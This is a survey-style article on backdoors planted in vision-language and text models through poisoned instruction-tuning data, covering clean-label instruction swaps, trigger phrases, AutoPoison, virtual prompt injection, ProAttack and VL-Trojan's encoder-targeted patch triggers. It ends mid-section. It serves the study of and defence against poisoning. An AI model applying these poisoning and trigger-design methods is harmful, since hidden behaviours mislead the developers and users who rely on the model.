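# Backdoors planted through instruction tuning in vision-language models

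## How vision-language models are built, tuned and backdoored

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can, for example, answer a question about a photograph or write a caption for it. Developers seldom train the whole model from scratch. They usually start with two pretrained parts, a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors and a language model that continues text, and join them with a smaller part called the connector. The next step is visual instruction tuning, in which they train the joined model on triplets of image, instruction and response so that it follows instructions about images.

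Many of the triplets come from crowd workers, public datasets or other models, and no developer reads them all. Someone who alters a few of them can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoored model might caption thousands of photographs correctly but name the wrong object or add an advertisement when a photograph contains a certain pattern. Its owner has little reason to suspect this, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger.

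### From an image to an answer

Take a photograph of three people loading suitcases into a black car in an underground garage, and the question of what challenges they face. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, use this example to present LLaVA, a model whose plain design many later ones copied. The photograph $I$ goes first into CLIP, a vision encoder that its makers had trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP returns a grid of vectors, $Z = g(I)$. Such a vector is an embedding, the form in which a model represents an image, a word or a sentence. The language model has embeddings of its own for words, in a different space, so LLaVA multiplies the image vectors by a matrix $W$ to carry them across:

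$$H = W \cdot Z$$

The vectors in $H$ have the same length as word embeddings. The language model receives them in a single sequence with the question's embeddings and processes the sequence as if it were all text. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The matrix $W$ is a projector, the simplest kind of connector. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a small two-layer network (*StableLLaVA*, 2023). In the version that *OnceSelect* (2026) tunes, this network turns image vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096. Other connectors compress the encoder's output. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built the Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors that pick out information from that output. It reduces an output of 257 vectors with 1,024 numbers each to 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue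 and colleagues (2022) used a resampler, which reduces any number of image features to 64 vectors. To let the text positions draw on these vectors, they inserted new cross-attention layers between the layers of the language model. Each new layer has a gate that starts at zero, so before training, the combined model produces the same output as the original language model.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, examined a model with a 743-billion-parameter language model. A simple linear classifier on the connector's output separated object from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. In that model, at least, the encoder and connector identify the concept and the language model puts it into words. This matters for backdoors because a trigger in the image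 can work only if it changes the vectors that come out of the encoder.

### The instruction-tuning loss

During tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to the responses in the dataset. For $N$ triplets of image $I_i$, instruction $x_i$ and response $y_i$, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Psi_{\text{ft}}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\Psi}(y_i \mid x_i, I_i), \qquad \log p_{\Psi}(y \mid x, I) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\Psi}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

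Here $\Psi$ is the set of all the model's parameters and $\Psi_{\text{ft}}$ is the set this stage trains. The second formula breaks a response of $T$ tokens into single-token predictions, each based on the image, the instruction and the earlier tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02, which training pushes towards zero.

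Liu and colleagues compute the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to predict the response from the image and the instruction. The loss does not measure whether the response is true or harmless, so whoever writes the responses determines what the model is trained to output.

### What "frozen" means

A frozen component is a part of the model whose parameters do not change during a given stage of training. Different parts of the same model are often frozen at different stages.

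| Model | Stage | Parts in training | Frozen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | main training | resampler, cross-attention layers | vision encoder, language model |
| Flamingo | later tuning for one task | the same, plus the vision encoder | language model |
| BLIP-2 | pretraining | Q-Former and its output layer | vision encoder, language model |
| BLIP-2 | tuning for captions or questions | Q-Former, vision encoder | language model |
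| LLaVA | alignment | projector | vision encoder, language model |
| LLaVA | instruction tuning | projector, language model | vision encoder |
| Qwen3-VL | alignment | projector | vision encoder, language model |
| Qwen3-VL | remaining pretraining | all parts | none |

In a Flamingo-type model, "the pretrained parts are frozen" means that only the connector can learn, so a backdoor has to fit into the connector. The phrase means something much weaker for LLaVA, where tuning changes billions of language-model parameters and a backdoor has far more room.

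One reason to freeze the pretrained parts is to reduce the computation needed for training. Li and colleagues trained their largest BLIP-2 model in under nine days on a single machine with 16 graphics processors, and it beat the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo by 8.7 points on a standard question-answering test with 54 times fewer trained parameters. The other reason is to keep what those parts learned in pretraining. When Alayrac and colleagues trained the language model along with the connector in their smallest model, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.7 and each training step took 2.42 seconds instead of 1.74. They attributed the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while training on a new objective.

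Practice has changed since those experiments. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual recipe as freezing the encoder and language model during alignment, then updating all parameters in instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues likewise write that most current models train the encoder and language model together. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) similarly describes a short alignment stage followed by pretraining that updates every part of the model. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) goes further and never freezes its vision encoder. But according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's open Gemma 4 models keep their vision encoders frozen in pretraining. The exception is the 12-billion-parameter version, which has no encoder and passes patches of pixels through a single large matrix.

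The evidence on whether it is better to freeze or train the encoder is limited. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls the published comparisons mixed, though its own encoder gained a lot from further training. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.63% on six benchmarks with the encoder frozen throughout staged training and 68.42% with the encoder trained. When the stages were merged into one, training the encoder gave the higher score, by less than a point.

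Freezing the vision encoder is still most visible among people who adapt a finished model or run experiments on a budget. *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows what it calls the standard LLaVA recipe, with a frozen encoder. *Read Before You Use* (2026) tunes Qwen3-VL with both the encoder and connector frozen, to preserve the visual representations and reduce cost. These people are also the most likely to tune on data that someone else collected. Backdoor research has mostly frozen the encoder too. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, trains the language model and projector by default and describes the frozen encoder as common practice. Its default results therefore apply more directly to adapted models than to a model like Qwen3-VL during its own pretraining.

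LoRA, the technique that *Read Before You Use* applies, blurs the word "frozen" further. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only things that training changes:

$$W' = W_0 + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a product of rank 16 needs only about 131,000 numbers. The adapter in *OliveGemma* (2026) has 23.75 million trained parameters, 0.78% of a 3-billion-parameter model, and takes up about 90 megabytes. A developer who uses LoRA can truthfully say the original weights are frozen, but the model's behaviour still changes because every input passes through $W'$.

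### A backdoor in numbers

Suppose a developer tunes a model on 10,000 triplets, of which an attacker has altered 100. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, is 1%. After tuning, a tester adds the trigger to 500 new inputs and gets the attacker's chosen output on 470, an attack success rate of 94%. Without the trigger, the same 500 inputs produce that output twice, a rate of 0.4%. The tester also measures clean performance, the model's score on inputs without a trigger. The backdoored model scores 119 and a model tuned on unaltered data scores 120, so the usual evaluation, which measures only clean performance, would have missed the attack.

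For captions, the clean score is normally CIDEr, which measures how far a caption shares words and phrases with human-written captions and gives more weight to rarer ones. CIDEr depends on style as well as accuracy. In *BackdoorVLM*, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 37.6 to around 138 after tuning on data that included poisoned examples, presumably because the model had mostly learned to write in the format of the reference captions. The fair comparison is with a model tuned in the same way on clean data. Success rates also need a baseline. When the attacker's aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests, the original LLaVA-1.5 already did so on 35.6% of the test inputs without a backdoor.

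The training objective shows how the two behaviours fit into one model. Split the dataset into clean examples $\mathcal{D}_c$ and poisoned examples $\mathcal{D}_b$, and write $\ell_c$ and $\ell_b$ for the loss on each:

$$\min_{\Psi_{\text{ft}}} \; \sum_{(I,x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c} \ell_c\big(f_\Psi(x,I),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(I',x',y')\in\mathcal{D}_b} \ell_b\big(f_\Psi(x',I'),\,y'\big)$$

An attacker who only alters data has no say over $\ell_b$ or $\lambda$. Both losses are then the ordinary tuning loss and $\lambda = 1$. (*BackdoorVLM* writes the objective with averages in place of sums. For such an attacker the sums are the safer reading, since ordinary training counts each example once and the poisoned term is as small as the poisoning rate.)

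A small term can still have an effect, because a response that the model gives a low probability adds much more to the loss than a likely one. Suppose each response is a single token. If the model gives the right token probability 0.9 on the 9,900 clean examples and gives the attacker's token probability 0.001 on the 100 poisoned ones, the poisoned examples account for about two fifths of the total loss at the start. Training can reduce both terms together if the model can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. If the encoder produced identical vectors with and without an image trigger, the two terms would require different outputs for the same input, and no change to later parts of the model could satisfy both. A frozen encoder therefore hinders some image triggers. It does not hinder text triggers in this way, or the text half of a bimodal trigger, which has one part in the image and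 one in the instruction.

### Who the attacker is

A data-level attacker can alter training examples but not the training procedure. The attacker does not choose the loss, the number of passes over the data or which parts of the model to freeze, and often does not know which vision encoder the victim uses. Without that knowledge, an attacker who wants to design an image trigger must use a surrogate encoder and hope the trigger also works on the victim's encoder. Some data-level attackers also use only clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has a correct answer, so a person checking the answers finds nothing wrong.

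A training-level attacker trains the model and then hands it over, so they can pick $\lambda$, write a separate loss for the poisoned examples and unfreeze any part of the model. The victim downloads the finished model and can inspect only its weights. In a data-level attack, the victim has the poisoned dataset and could in principle find the altered examples.

Earlier studies mixed attackers who run the training with attackers who can only alter the data, so *BackdoorVLM* describes their threat models as often incomparable. A 99% success rate for an attacker who ran the training is weak evidence of what a hundred altered triplets could do in someone else's dataset. Freezing part of the model protects against neither attacker if that part was compromised before the developer obtained it.

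Backdoors also differ from attacks that act only on the input. To make an adversarial image, the attacker takes a finished model and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the picture that produces a chosen output $y^*$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\Psi(x, I+\delta),\, y^*\big) \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ kept small}$$

An adversarial image attack changes the image and leaves the parameters $\Psi$ fixed, whereas a backdoor attack changes the parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish adversarial attacks from poisoning by the access each requires. Adversarial attacks manipulate inputs at test time and need no training data, while poisoning assumes access to the training set. Prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in the text or image that a model receives, also needs no access to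 the training set. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, likewise separate it from poisoning, which affects training.

Testing a suspicious input on a copy of the model tuned on clean data can help distinguish a backdoor trigger from an adversarial image or an injected prompt. An adversarial image or injected prompt will often work on the clean copy too, because it exploits behavior the model already has. A backdoor trigger should do nothing unusual there, since the link between the trigger and the output exists only in the altered weights. Filtering inputs may stop an injected prompt, but a backdoor remains in the model until someone changes the weights or discards the model.

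### Where the tuning data come from

A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote almost all of the 158,000 examples in LLaVA's first tuning set. Liu and colleagues gave it the captions and object positions for photographs from the public COCO collection, and it used these to write the questions and answers. The only human annotations were a few examples of each type, which the team wrote to show the format. Because GPT-4 had no access to the images, an error or a planted phrase in a caption could pass straight into an answer. For LLaVA-1.5 the set grew to 665,000 examples, partly by adding existing question-answering datasets.

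Crowdsourcing is an older source of tuning data. When Li and colleagues tuned BLIP-2 to answer questions, they included examples from Visual Genome, which crowd workers annotated. A single worker usually contributes few answers, so an attacker would need many accounts or an attack that works at a very low poisoning rate, whereas someone who publishes or hosts an entire dataset can alter any number of examples.

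Recent models combine these sources on a larger scale. Qwen3-VL's tuning set has about 1.2 million examples, which its developers synthesised or selected from open datasets and the web. One per cent of this set would be 12,000 examples, compared with 1,580 for one per cent of the original LLaVA set. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* acknowledges that such data are noisy and describes two rounds of filtering. The first drops or rewrites poor queries. The second removes responses that break formatting rules or could be harmful, and uses other models to score the rest for correctness, clarity and use of the image. These checks might well catch a crude poisoned example whose answer plainly contradicts its picture, but a clean-label example has a correct answer and could score as well as the unpoisoned examples.

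Lee and colleagues trained their connector on 131,072 conversations. The images came from 13 public sources, and another model, Kimi-K3, wrote all the questions and answers. The team recorded the source, licence and checksum of every image. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, will reveal that an image was swapped after the record was made, but not that it was already poisoned when the public source supplied it. It also doesn't protect against a fault in the model that wrote the text.

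## 2023: malicious instructions in text-only language models

Most checks on tuning data test whether the response is correct, clear and harmless. The instruction attracts less suspicion because a question can't be wrong in the way an answer can. In 2023, several research groups found ways to exploit this in text-only models. Some replaced the instruction and left the answer unchanged, while others kept ordinary instructions and slanted the answers.

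### Why following instructions might expose a model

A classifier built only to judge film reviews performs one task, but an instruction-tuned model may have to label a review's sentiment, give it a title or translate it into French, depending only on the instruction. Tuning therefore trains the model to change its output sharply when a few words of the instruction change.

In *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), Xu and colleagues conjectured that this dependence is a weakness. If one wording of the instruction always appears with the same output in the training data, the model should learn the link from few examples. The link should also transfer to other tasks, since instruction tuning teaches the model to apply instructions to new inputs.

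If they are right, a trigger should work better in the instruction than in the text the instruction applies to. Models that follow instructions well should also be easier to poison than models that never learned to follow them. The experiments of 2023 support the prediction about placement, but the results on which models are easiest to poison are much less consistent.

### Replacing only the instruction

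Xu and colleagues tuned FLAN-T5, Google's instruction-following text model, on four public classification datasets and altered about 1% of the examples. Write each example as an instruction $s$, a text $t$ and its correct label $y$. The attacker picks a target label $y^*$ and a new instruction $s^*$, then swaps the instruction on some of the examples that already have that label:

$$(s,\, t_i,\, y^*) \;\longrightarrow\; (s^*,\, t_i,\, y^*)$$

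The attacker leaves the text and label unchanged, so this is clean-label poisoning. At test time the attacker puts $s^*$ in front of texts from other classes, and the attack succeeds when the model gives the target label.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and the attacker puts the new instruction on 100 positive ones. Someone who reads all 100 will find sensible questions with correct answers. But the answer is always "positive" under the new instruction, compared with 4,900 times out of 9,900 under the usual one. The model can therefore learn to answer "positive" whenever the new instruction appears, whatever the review says. In the actual experiments, the malicious instructions totalled only about 1,000 tokens.

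| What the attacker changed | Average attack success rate on FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|
| Whole instruction, replaced by a plausible one for the task | 95.4% |
| Whole instruction, replaced by an unrelated one | 80.4% |
| Instruction, with a rare token inserted | 21.9% |
| The text to be classified (best attack of this kind) | 46.0% |

The best attack on the text did less than half as well as a plausible new instruction, as the conjecture predicts. But placement can't be the whole explanation, because a rare token in the instruction reached only 21.9%. With a rare token, the model still receives the usual request almost unchanged and may carry it out. Replacing the instruction removes that request, so the model has to infer what the new wording means from examples that all have the same answer. However, a whole sentence also changes the input more than one token does, and that alone may make it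 easier to learn.

The plausible instruction beat the unrelated one by 15 points, and the odd token, which a reader or filter would notice most easily, did worst. The attacker therefore lost no effectiveness by sounding natural, which makes the poisoning harder to find by inspecting the dataset. Instruction datasets often include several wordings of the same task on purpose, so one more hardly stands out. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Xu and colleagues also tried rewriting the instruction in a biblical style or with unusual syntax.

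Without further training, poisoned models showed the backdoor on 15 text-generation datasets that had not been poisoned. An attacker could also reuse an instruction made for one dataset directly on many others, without having to design a new trigger each time.

Further fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor in these experiments, probably because clean examples don't contain the trigger. The loss on them is the same whether or not the model still reacts to the trigger, so training does not directly discourage that reaction. The backdoor might still fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

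Two other measures helped somewhat. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The other was placing clean demonstrations (worked examples with correct answers) before the test input. RLHF probably has the same difficulty as fine-tuning, since raters can't mark down behaviour they never see. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes these backdoors as resistant to mitigation, which is fair for further fine-tuning but a little strong for RLHF and demonstrations.

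### A phrase that spreads to other tasks

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put the trigger in the text and left the instruction unchanged. The trigger was a name or short phrase, and they aimed to make the model treat any text containing it as positive. They trained Tk-Instruct, another instruction-following text model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five of them poisoned. They tested it on 13 datasets it had not seen, including product reviews and comments with hate speech.

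With 100 mislabelled poisoned examples, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts as positive when they contained the trigger phrase. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. One hundred examples made up about 2% of the training data.

The gap between wrong and correct labels makes sense in the simple linear classifier that Wan and colleagues use to reason about the attack. Let $x_T$ be the number of times the phrase occurs in a text, $w_T$ the weight the classifier gives it, and $p$ the probability the classifier assigns to "positive". For an example with the label "positive", the gradient of the loss is

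$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1-p)$$

If the text is positive, $p$ might be 0.9, and each occurrence of the trigger phrase raises the phrase's weight by an amount proportional to 0.1. If the text is negative and the label is false, $p$ might be 0.1, and the increase is nine times as large. A correctly labeled example teaches the model little about the trigger, because the model can already predict the label from the rest of the text.

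By this reasoning, correct labels should have hampered the instruction attack too, yet Xu and colleagues averaged 95.4% success at a lower poisoning rate. The difference fits the idea that a model relies more on its instruction than on the text. However, the results are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues measured success on the datasets the model was tuned on, while Wan and colleagues used new ones, which is a harder test.

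A second experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests that a backdoor spreads widely to other tasks only if the poisoned examples cover a variety of tasks. They wanted the model to fail at any task, from translation to summarising, whenever the phrase appeared, and they divided 756 poisoned examples among different numbers of training tasks. When all the examples went into two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a clean model (a clean model also loses points because inserting the phrase can make the reference answer wrong). When the same number of examples covered 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

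The model also learned the link more slowly than it learned the tasks. After two passes over the training data, the first attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, although accuracy on ordinary inputs was already within 4.5% of its final level. After ten passes, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time. So "easily learned" holds for a phrase inside the text only if the developer trains for long enough.

### Ordinary instructions with slanted answers

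An attacker can also leave the instructions unchanged and alter the answers the model is trained on. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduces AutoPoison, which uses a second language model to write these answers. The attacker adds a request to ordinary instructions, for example to mention a brand, and the second model follows it when answering. The attacker then removes the request and pairs the original instruction with the slanted answer. This isn't a backdoor by the strict definition because it has no trigger, and the aim is for the trained model to mention the brand in answers of every kind.

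The main result is that the poisoned answers look ordinary. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values indicate more fluent writing. The original answers in the dataset had a perplexity of 3.90, compared with 4.86 for AutoPoison's answers and 7.38 for answers with the brand crudely inserted. In another version of the attack, the second model wrote excuses for refusing harmless requests, and these scored 3.68, lower than the originals. A filter that looks for clumsy text would catch few of AutoPoison's answers. The brand answers followed their instructions somewhat less closely, with a coherence score of 0.51 against 0.62 for the originals.

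Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made the slant depend on the topic. The attacker chooses a set of instructions $\mathcal{X}_t$, such as all questions about a certain politician, and a hidden request $p$, such as to be negative. The poisoned model $M$ should then behave as follows, where $\oplus$ means adding the request to the end of the instruction:

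$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The poisoned examples pair normal questions about the topic with answers that a language model wrote while following the hidden request. The request itself never appears in the training data or in anything a user types. Alpaca, a text model tuned on 52,000 examples, gave no negative answers about the politician when its data were clean. After Yan and colleagues poisoned 52 examples (0.1%), 40% of its answers about the politician were negative.

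They also compared their method with AutoPoison at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives the share of negative answers. "Open request" means the clean model received the request as part of its instruction.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, open request | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| An AI company | 6.0% | 21.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% |
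| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 32.0% |

AutoPoison attached its slanted answers to randomly chosen instructions, presumably few of which were about the topic. So the last two columns mostly measure how much it helps to poison instructions about the trigger topic. Yan and colleagues suspect that the company was the easiest target because the pretraining data contained less about it than about abortion.

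The open-request column fits poorly with the conjecture about obedience. When explicitly asked to be negative about the politician, clean Alpaca complied in 11% of its answers, but 520 training examples raised the share of negative answers to 44.5% without any such request. A model can evidently learn a behaviour from examples even if it is bad at producing that behaviour on request.

Slanted answers are also easier to detect than a swapped instruction paired with a correct answer. On questions about the politician, GPT-4's average rating of the responses fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, and a filter that scored the quality of training examples caught most of the poisoned ones in most settings.

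If obedience were the weakness, larger models, which usually follow instructions better, should be easier to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* repeats this as a finding about instruction tuning, but the data are mixed:

- When the goal was a positive label, Tk-Instruct with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the version with 770 million. When the goal was to break every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0.
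- In the AutoPoison experiments, larger models mentioned the brand more often, but the middle-sized one was quickest to learn to refuse.
- Virtual prompt injection slanted opinions about equally well in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. It was worse at making the larger one insert a line of code.

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Llama-2, the newest of three similarly sized models, resisted AutoPoison better than the other two at poisoning rates up to 5%. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) still describes instruction tuning as vulnerable to poisoning, especially when the data come from human annotators or open sources.

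### An ordinary prompt as the trigger

The conjecture also implies that models without instruction tuning should be harder to attack through the instruction. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) provide relevant evidence in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, although they did not set out to test this. They attacked older models such as BERT, which fills in missing words and was not trained to follow instructions. To use such a model as a classifier, a developer adds a prompt with a blank to each text, and the word the model puts in the blank gives the label.

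Their attack, ProAttack, puts one natural prompt on some examples of the target class and a different natural prompt on all other examples, leaving every label correct. The poisoned data therefore have nearly the same form as those of Xu and colleagues, and the result was just as strong. On film reviews, the smaller version of BERT gave the target label to every triggered test input, while its accuracy on clean inputs was 91.68%, compared with 91.61% for a model tuned without the attack. A consistent pairing of wording and label is therefore enough to create this type of backdoor, even in a model that can't follow instructions.

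ProAttack's reputation for needing very few examples comes from separate experiments with tiny training sets. After Zhao and colleagues poisoned six film reviews, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But the training set had only 16 examples per class, so six was nearly a fifth of it. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, an article from March 2026, reports on a later, larger study of the attack. In that study, ProAttack also worked on summaries of radiology reports, and four established defences failed to stop it consistently, though low-rank tuning weakened it considerably.

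When an attacker uses a natural prompt as the trigger, real users may type something close to it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, planted ProAttack in BERT and tried four other prompts that people commonly use for the same task, most of them shortened forms of the trigger. The intended trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the other four succeeded between 77.5% and 99.0% of the time. On a clean model, none of the prompts exceeded 11.2%. BERT had linked the target label to similar prompts as well, so an ordinary user could set off the backdoor by accident and notice that something was wrong.

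Xie and colleagues then added clean examples with partial versions of the trigger, to teach the model to react only to the full wording. Accidental activation fell below 15% at poisoning rates up to 5%, but the attack became much weaker, with a success rate of roughly 20% at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 2%. The gap between this and the 95.4% that FLAN-T5 reached at about 1% can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone, because the added clean examples made the task harder for BERT. A better test would be to give the same poisoned data to one model before and after instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues used only models without instruction tuning, so their results don't provide this comparison.

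Xie and colleagues argue that a backdoor works as a shortcut rather than through obedience, and that its strength comes from the contrast between the trigger and the text that accompanies it. When the text only weakly suggests the target label, the trigger is more useful for predicting it. The factor $(1-p)$ in the linear classifier implies the same. This account explains ProAttack's success on BERT better than the conjecture does. It is less able to explain the gap between attacks on the instruction and attacks on the text, since all of them pair a trigger with the target label. Both explanations could be partly right, with contrast creating the link between trigger and label and instruction tuning reducing the number of examples needed.

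Research on the internal workings of language models gives the conjecture some indirect support. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning adjusts attention heads to capture relationships relevant to the instruction. (Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on.) If that finding holds, a malicious instruction acts on parts of the model that tuning has already made sensitive to wording.

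Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, also found that backdoors reuse attention heads the model already relies on. They studied models with a trigger that switches the output to another language. For each model, they compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that matter most for the output language in normal use. The two lists shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list. These backdoors date from pretraining, so the result is only an analogy for backdoors that arise in instruction tuning.

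### What text alone could not settle

In all these experiments, the trigger appeared only alongside other text. In a vision-language model, the instruction shares the input with a large number of image vectors, and the picture often determines most of the answer. A captioning dataset may use almost the same instruction throughout. A model tuned on it might learn to ignore the instruction, which would weaken a trigger placed there, or it might become more sensitive to unfamiliar wording. Text-only results could not show which would happen, although comparisons from late 2025 found that text triggers usually dominate image triggers.

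The success rates were also a poor guide to how well such attacks would work on vision-language models, which mostly write captions and free answers. Rates above 90% came mainly from classification, where the attacker only has to push the model towards one of a few labels. Open-ended writing was harder to control. At a poisoning rate of 1%, virtual prompt injection produced the wanted slant in 32% to 72% of answers and inserted its line of code in 39.6% of programs. The figures for slant understate how well the model had learned the behaviour, because some of the test questions left little room for a negative opinion.

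The text-only work also did not show how small a part of a model can hold such a backdoor. Yan and colleagues, for instance, updated every weight of Alpaca in their main experiments. This is comparable to tuning LLaVA, but tuning a Flamingo-type model updates only the connector.

The attackers also never had to deal with an unknown vision encoder, because an instruction reaches every model as words.

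## Early 2024: a backdoor learned by the connector alone

In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used poisoned instruction data to attack OpenFlamingo, an open replication of the vision-language model Flamingo. As in Flamingo, the vision encoder and language model stay frozen during tuning, so only the connector can learn the backdoor.

Liang and colleagues assumed a data-level attacker. In most of their experiments, the attacker also has a copy of the victim's vision encoder, but not of the connector or the language model. This is fairly realistic for OpenFlamingo, because every size of the model uses the same public CLIP encoder.

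### Two answers to nearly the same input

Let $v(I)$ be the embedding that the frozen encoder produces for an image $I$, and let $\hat I$ be the same image with a trigger added. The connector's parameters $\psi$ are the only ones that tuning can change. For a clean example with response $y$ and a poisoned one with the attacker's response $\hat y$, tuning tries to achieve both of these at once:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \log p_{\psi}\big(y \mid x, v(I)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\psi}\ \log p_{\psi}\big(\hat y \mid x, v(\hat I)\big)$$

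If the trigger is a small plain patch, $v(\hat I)$ is almost the same as $v(I)$. The two goals then require different responses to nearly the same input, and a change to $\psi$ that helps with one tends to hurt the other. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, there are about 200 clean examples for each poisoned one, so training usually favors the clean examples.

If the encoder is trainable, the conflict can disappear during training, because the encoder can learn to give triggered images distinctive embeddings. When Liang and colleagues plotted the embeddings, clean and triggered images formed two separate groups with the trainable encoder but largely overlapped with the frozen one. They probably overlapped because CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions, which seldom mention a small square in the corner of a picture.

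*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar obstacle in an older type of model. Those models answered questions about images using a frozen object detector, which passed on features only for the objects it detected most confidently. The detector could distort a plain patch or drop it. When Walmer and colleagues put one trigger in the image and another in the question, the models learned to react to the trigger in the question alone.

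Walmer and colleagues solved this by optimising the patch until the detector reported a chosen object with a chosen attribute, such as purple flowers. The attack then succeeded more than 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. But they assumed an attacker who controls training, whereas the attacker in *VL-Trojan* can alter only the data. CLIP also outputs only vectors, so the patch can't be optimised towards a detected object.

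### A worked linear case

A simplified model shows why the distance between the two embeddings matters so much. Suppose the connector and everything after it reduce to a single score, $s = w \cdot v + b$. The model gives the attacker's response when the score is positive and a normal response when it is negative. For reliable behaviour, a clean image should score $-5$ and its triggered version $+5$. With a logistic function, these scores give a 0.7% and a 99.3% chance of the attacker's response.

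Subtracting one score from the other removes $b$ and leaves

$$w \cdot \big(v(\hat I) - v(I)\big) = 10.$$

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\lVert w \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{10}{\lVert v(\hat I) - v(I) \rVert}.$$

The weight vector needs a norm of at least 100 if the embeddings are 0.1 apart, but a norm of 10 can be enough if they are 1 apart.

Tuning changes the weights in small steps, so a few poisoned examples may not make them large enough for the attack to work. Large weights also make the model react to ordinary differences between images. With a norm of 100, a clean photograph whose embedding differs by 0.1 in the direction of $w$ also gains 10 points and sets off the backdoor. Training on clean examples penalises this, which tends to reduce the weights again.

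A real connector isn't linear, but the same reasoning applies. If its output can change by at most $K$ for each unit of change in its input, then $K$ must be at least 10 divided by the distance between the embeddings.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, offer indirect evidence that backdoors rely on large weights. They trained backdoors into the connector of LLaVA-1.5 and then reset some rows of its weight matrices to their original values. For five of six attacks on captioning, resetting the rows with the largest norms worked better than resetting the same number of random rows. In one case, the attack's success rate was 9.9% after resetting the largest rows, compared with 34.1% after resetting random ones. This evidence is weak because the largest rows may have more influence on the output whether or not they hold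 the backdoor.

The bound above concerns a single image, but a useful trigger has to work on many. Suppose it moves the embeddings of $n$ images by a distance $d$ each, in directions at right angles to one another. One weight vector must then raise the score by 10 along every direction, which requires

$$\lVert w \rVert \ge \frac{10\sqrt{n}}{d}.$$

For 100 images and $d = 1$, the minimum is 100, the same as for a single image whose embedding moves by only 0.1. But if all the shifts point the same way, the minimum stays at 10. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that moves embeddings far and in a consistent direction.

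### Designing the image trigger around the encoder

The attacker can't alter the encoder but can choose the patch, so Liang and colleagues optimised a patch to make the frozen encoder give triggered images unusual embeddings. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.995 and a distance of 1 to a cosine of 0.5.

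The first part of their objective pushes triggered embeddings away from clean ones:

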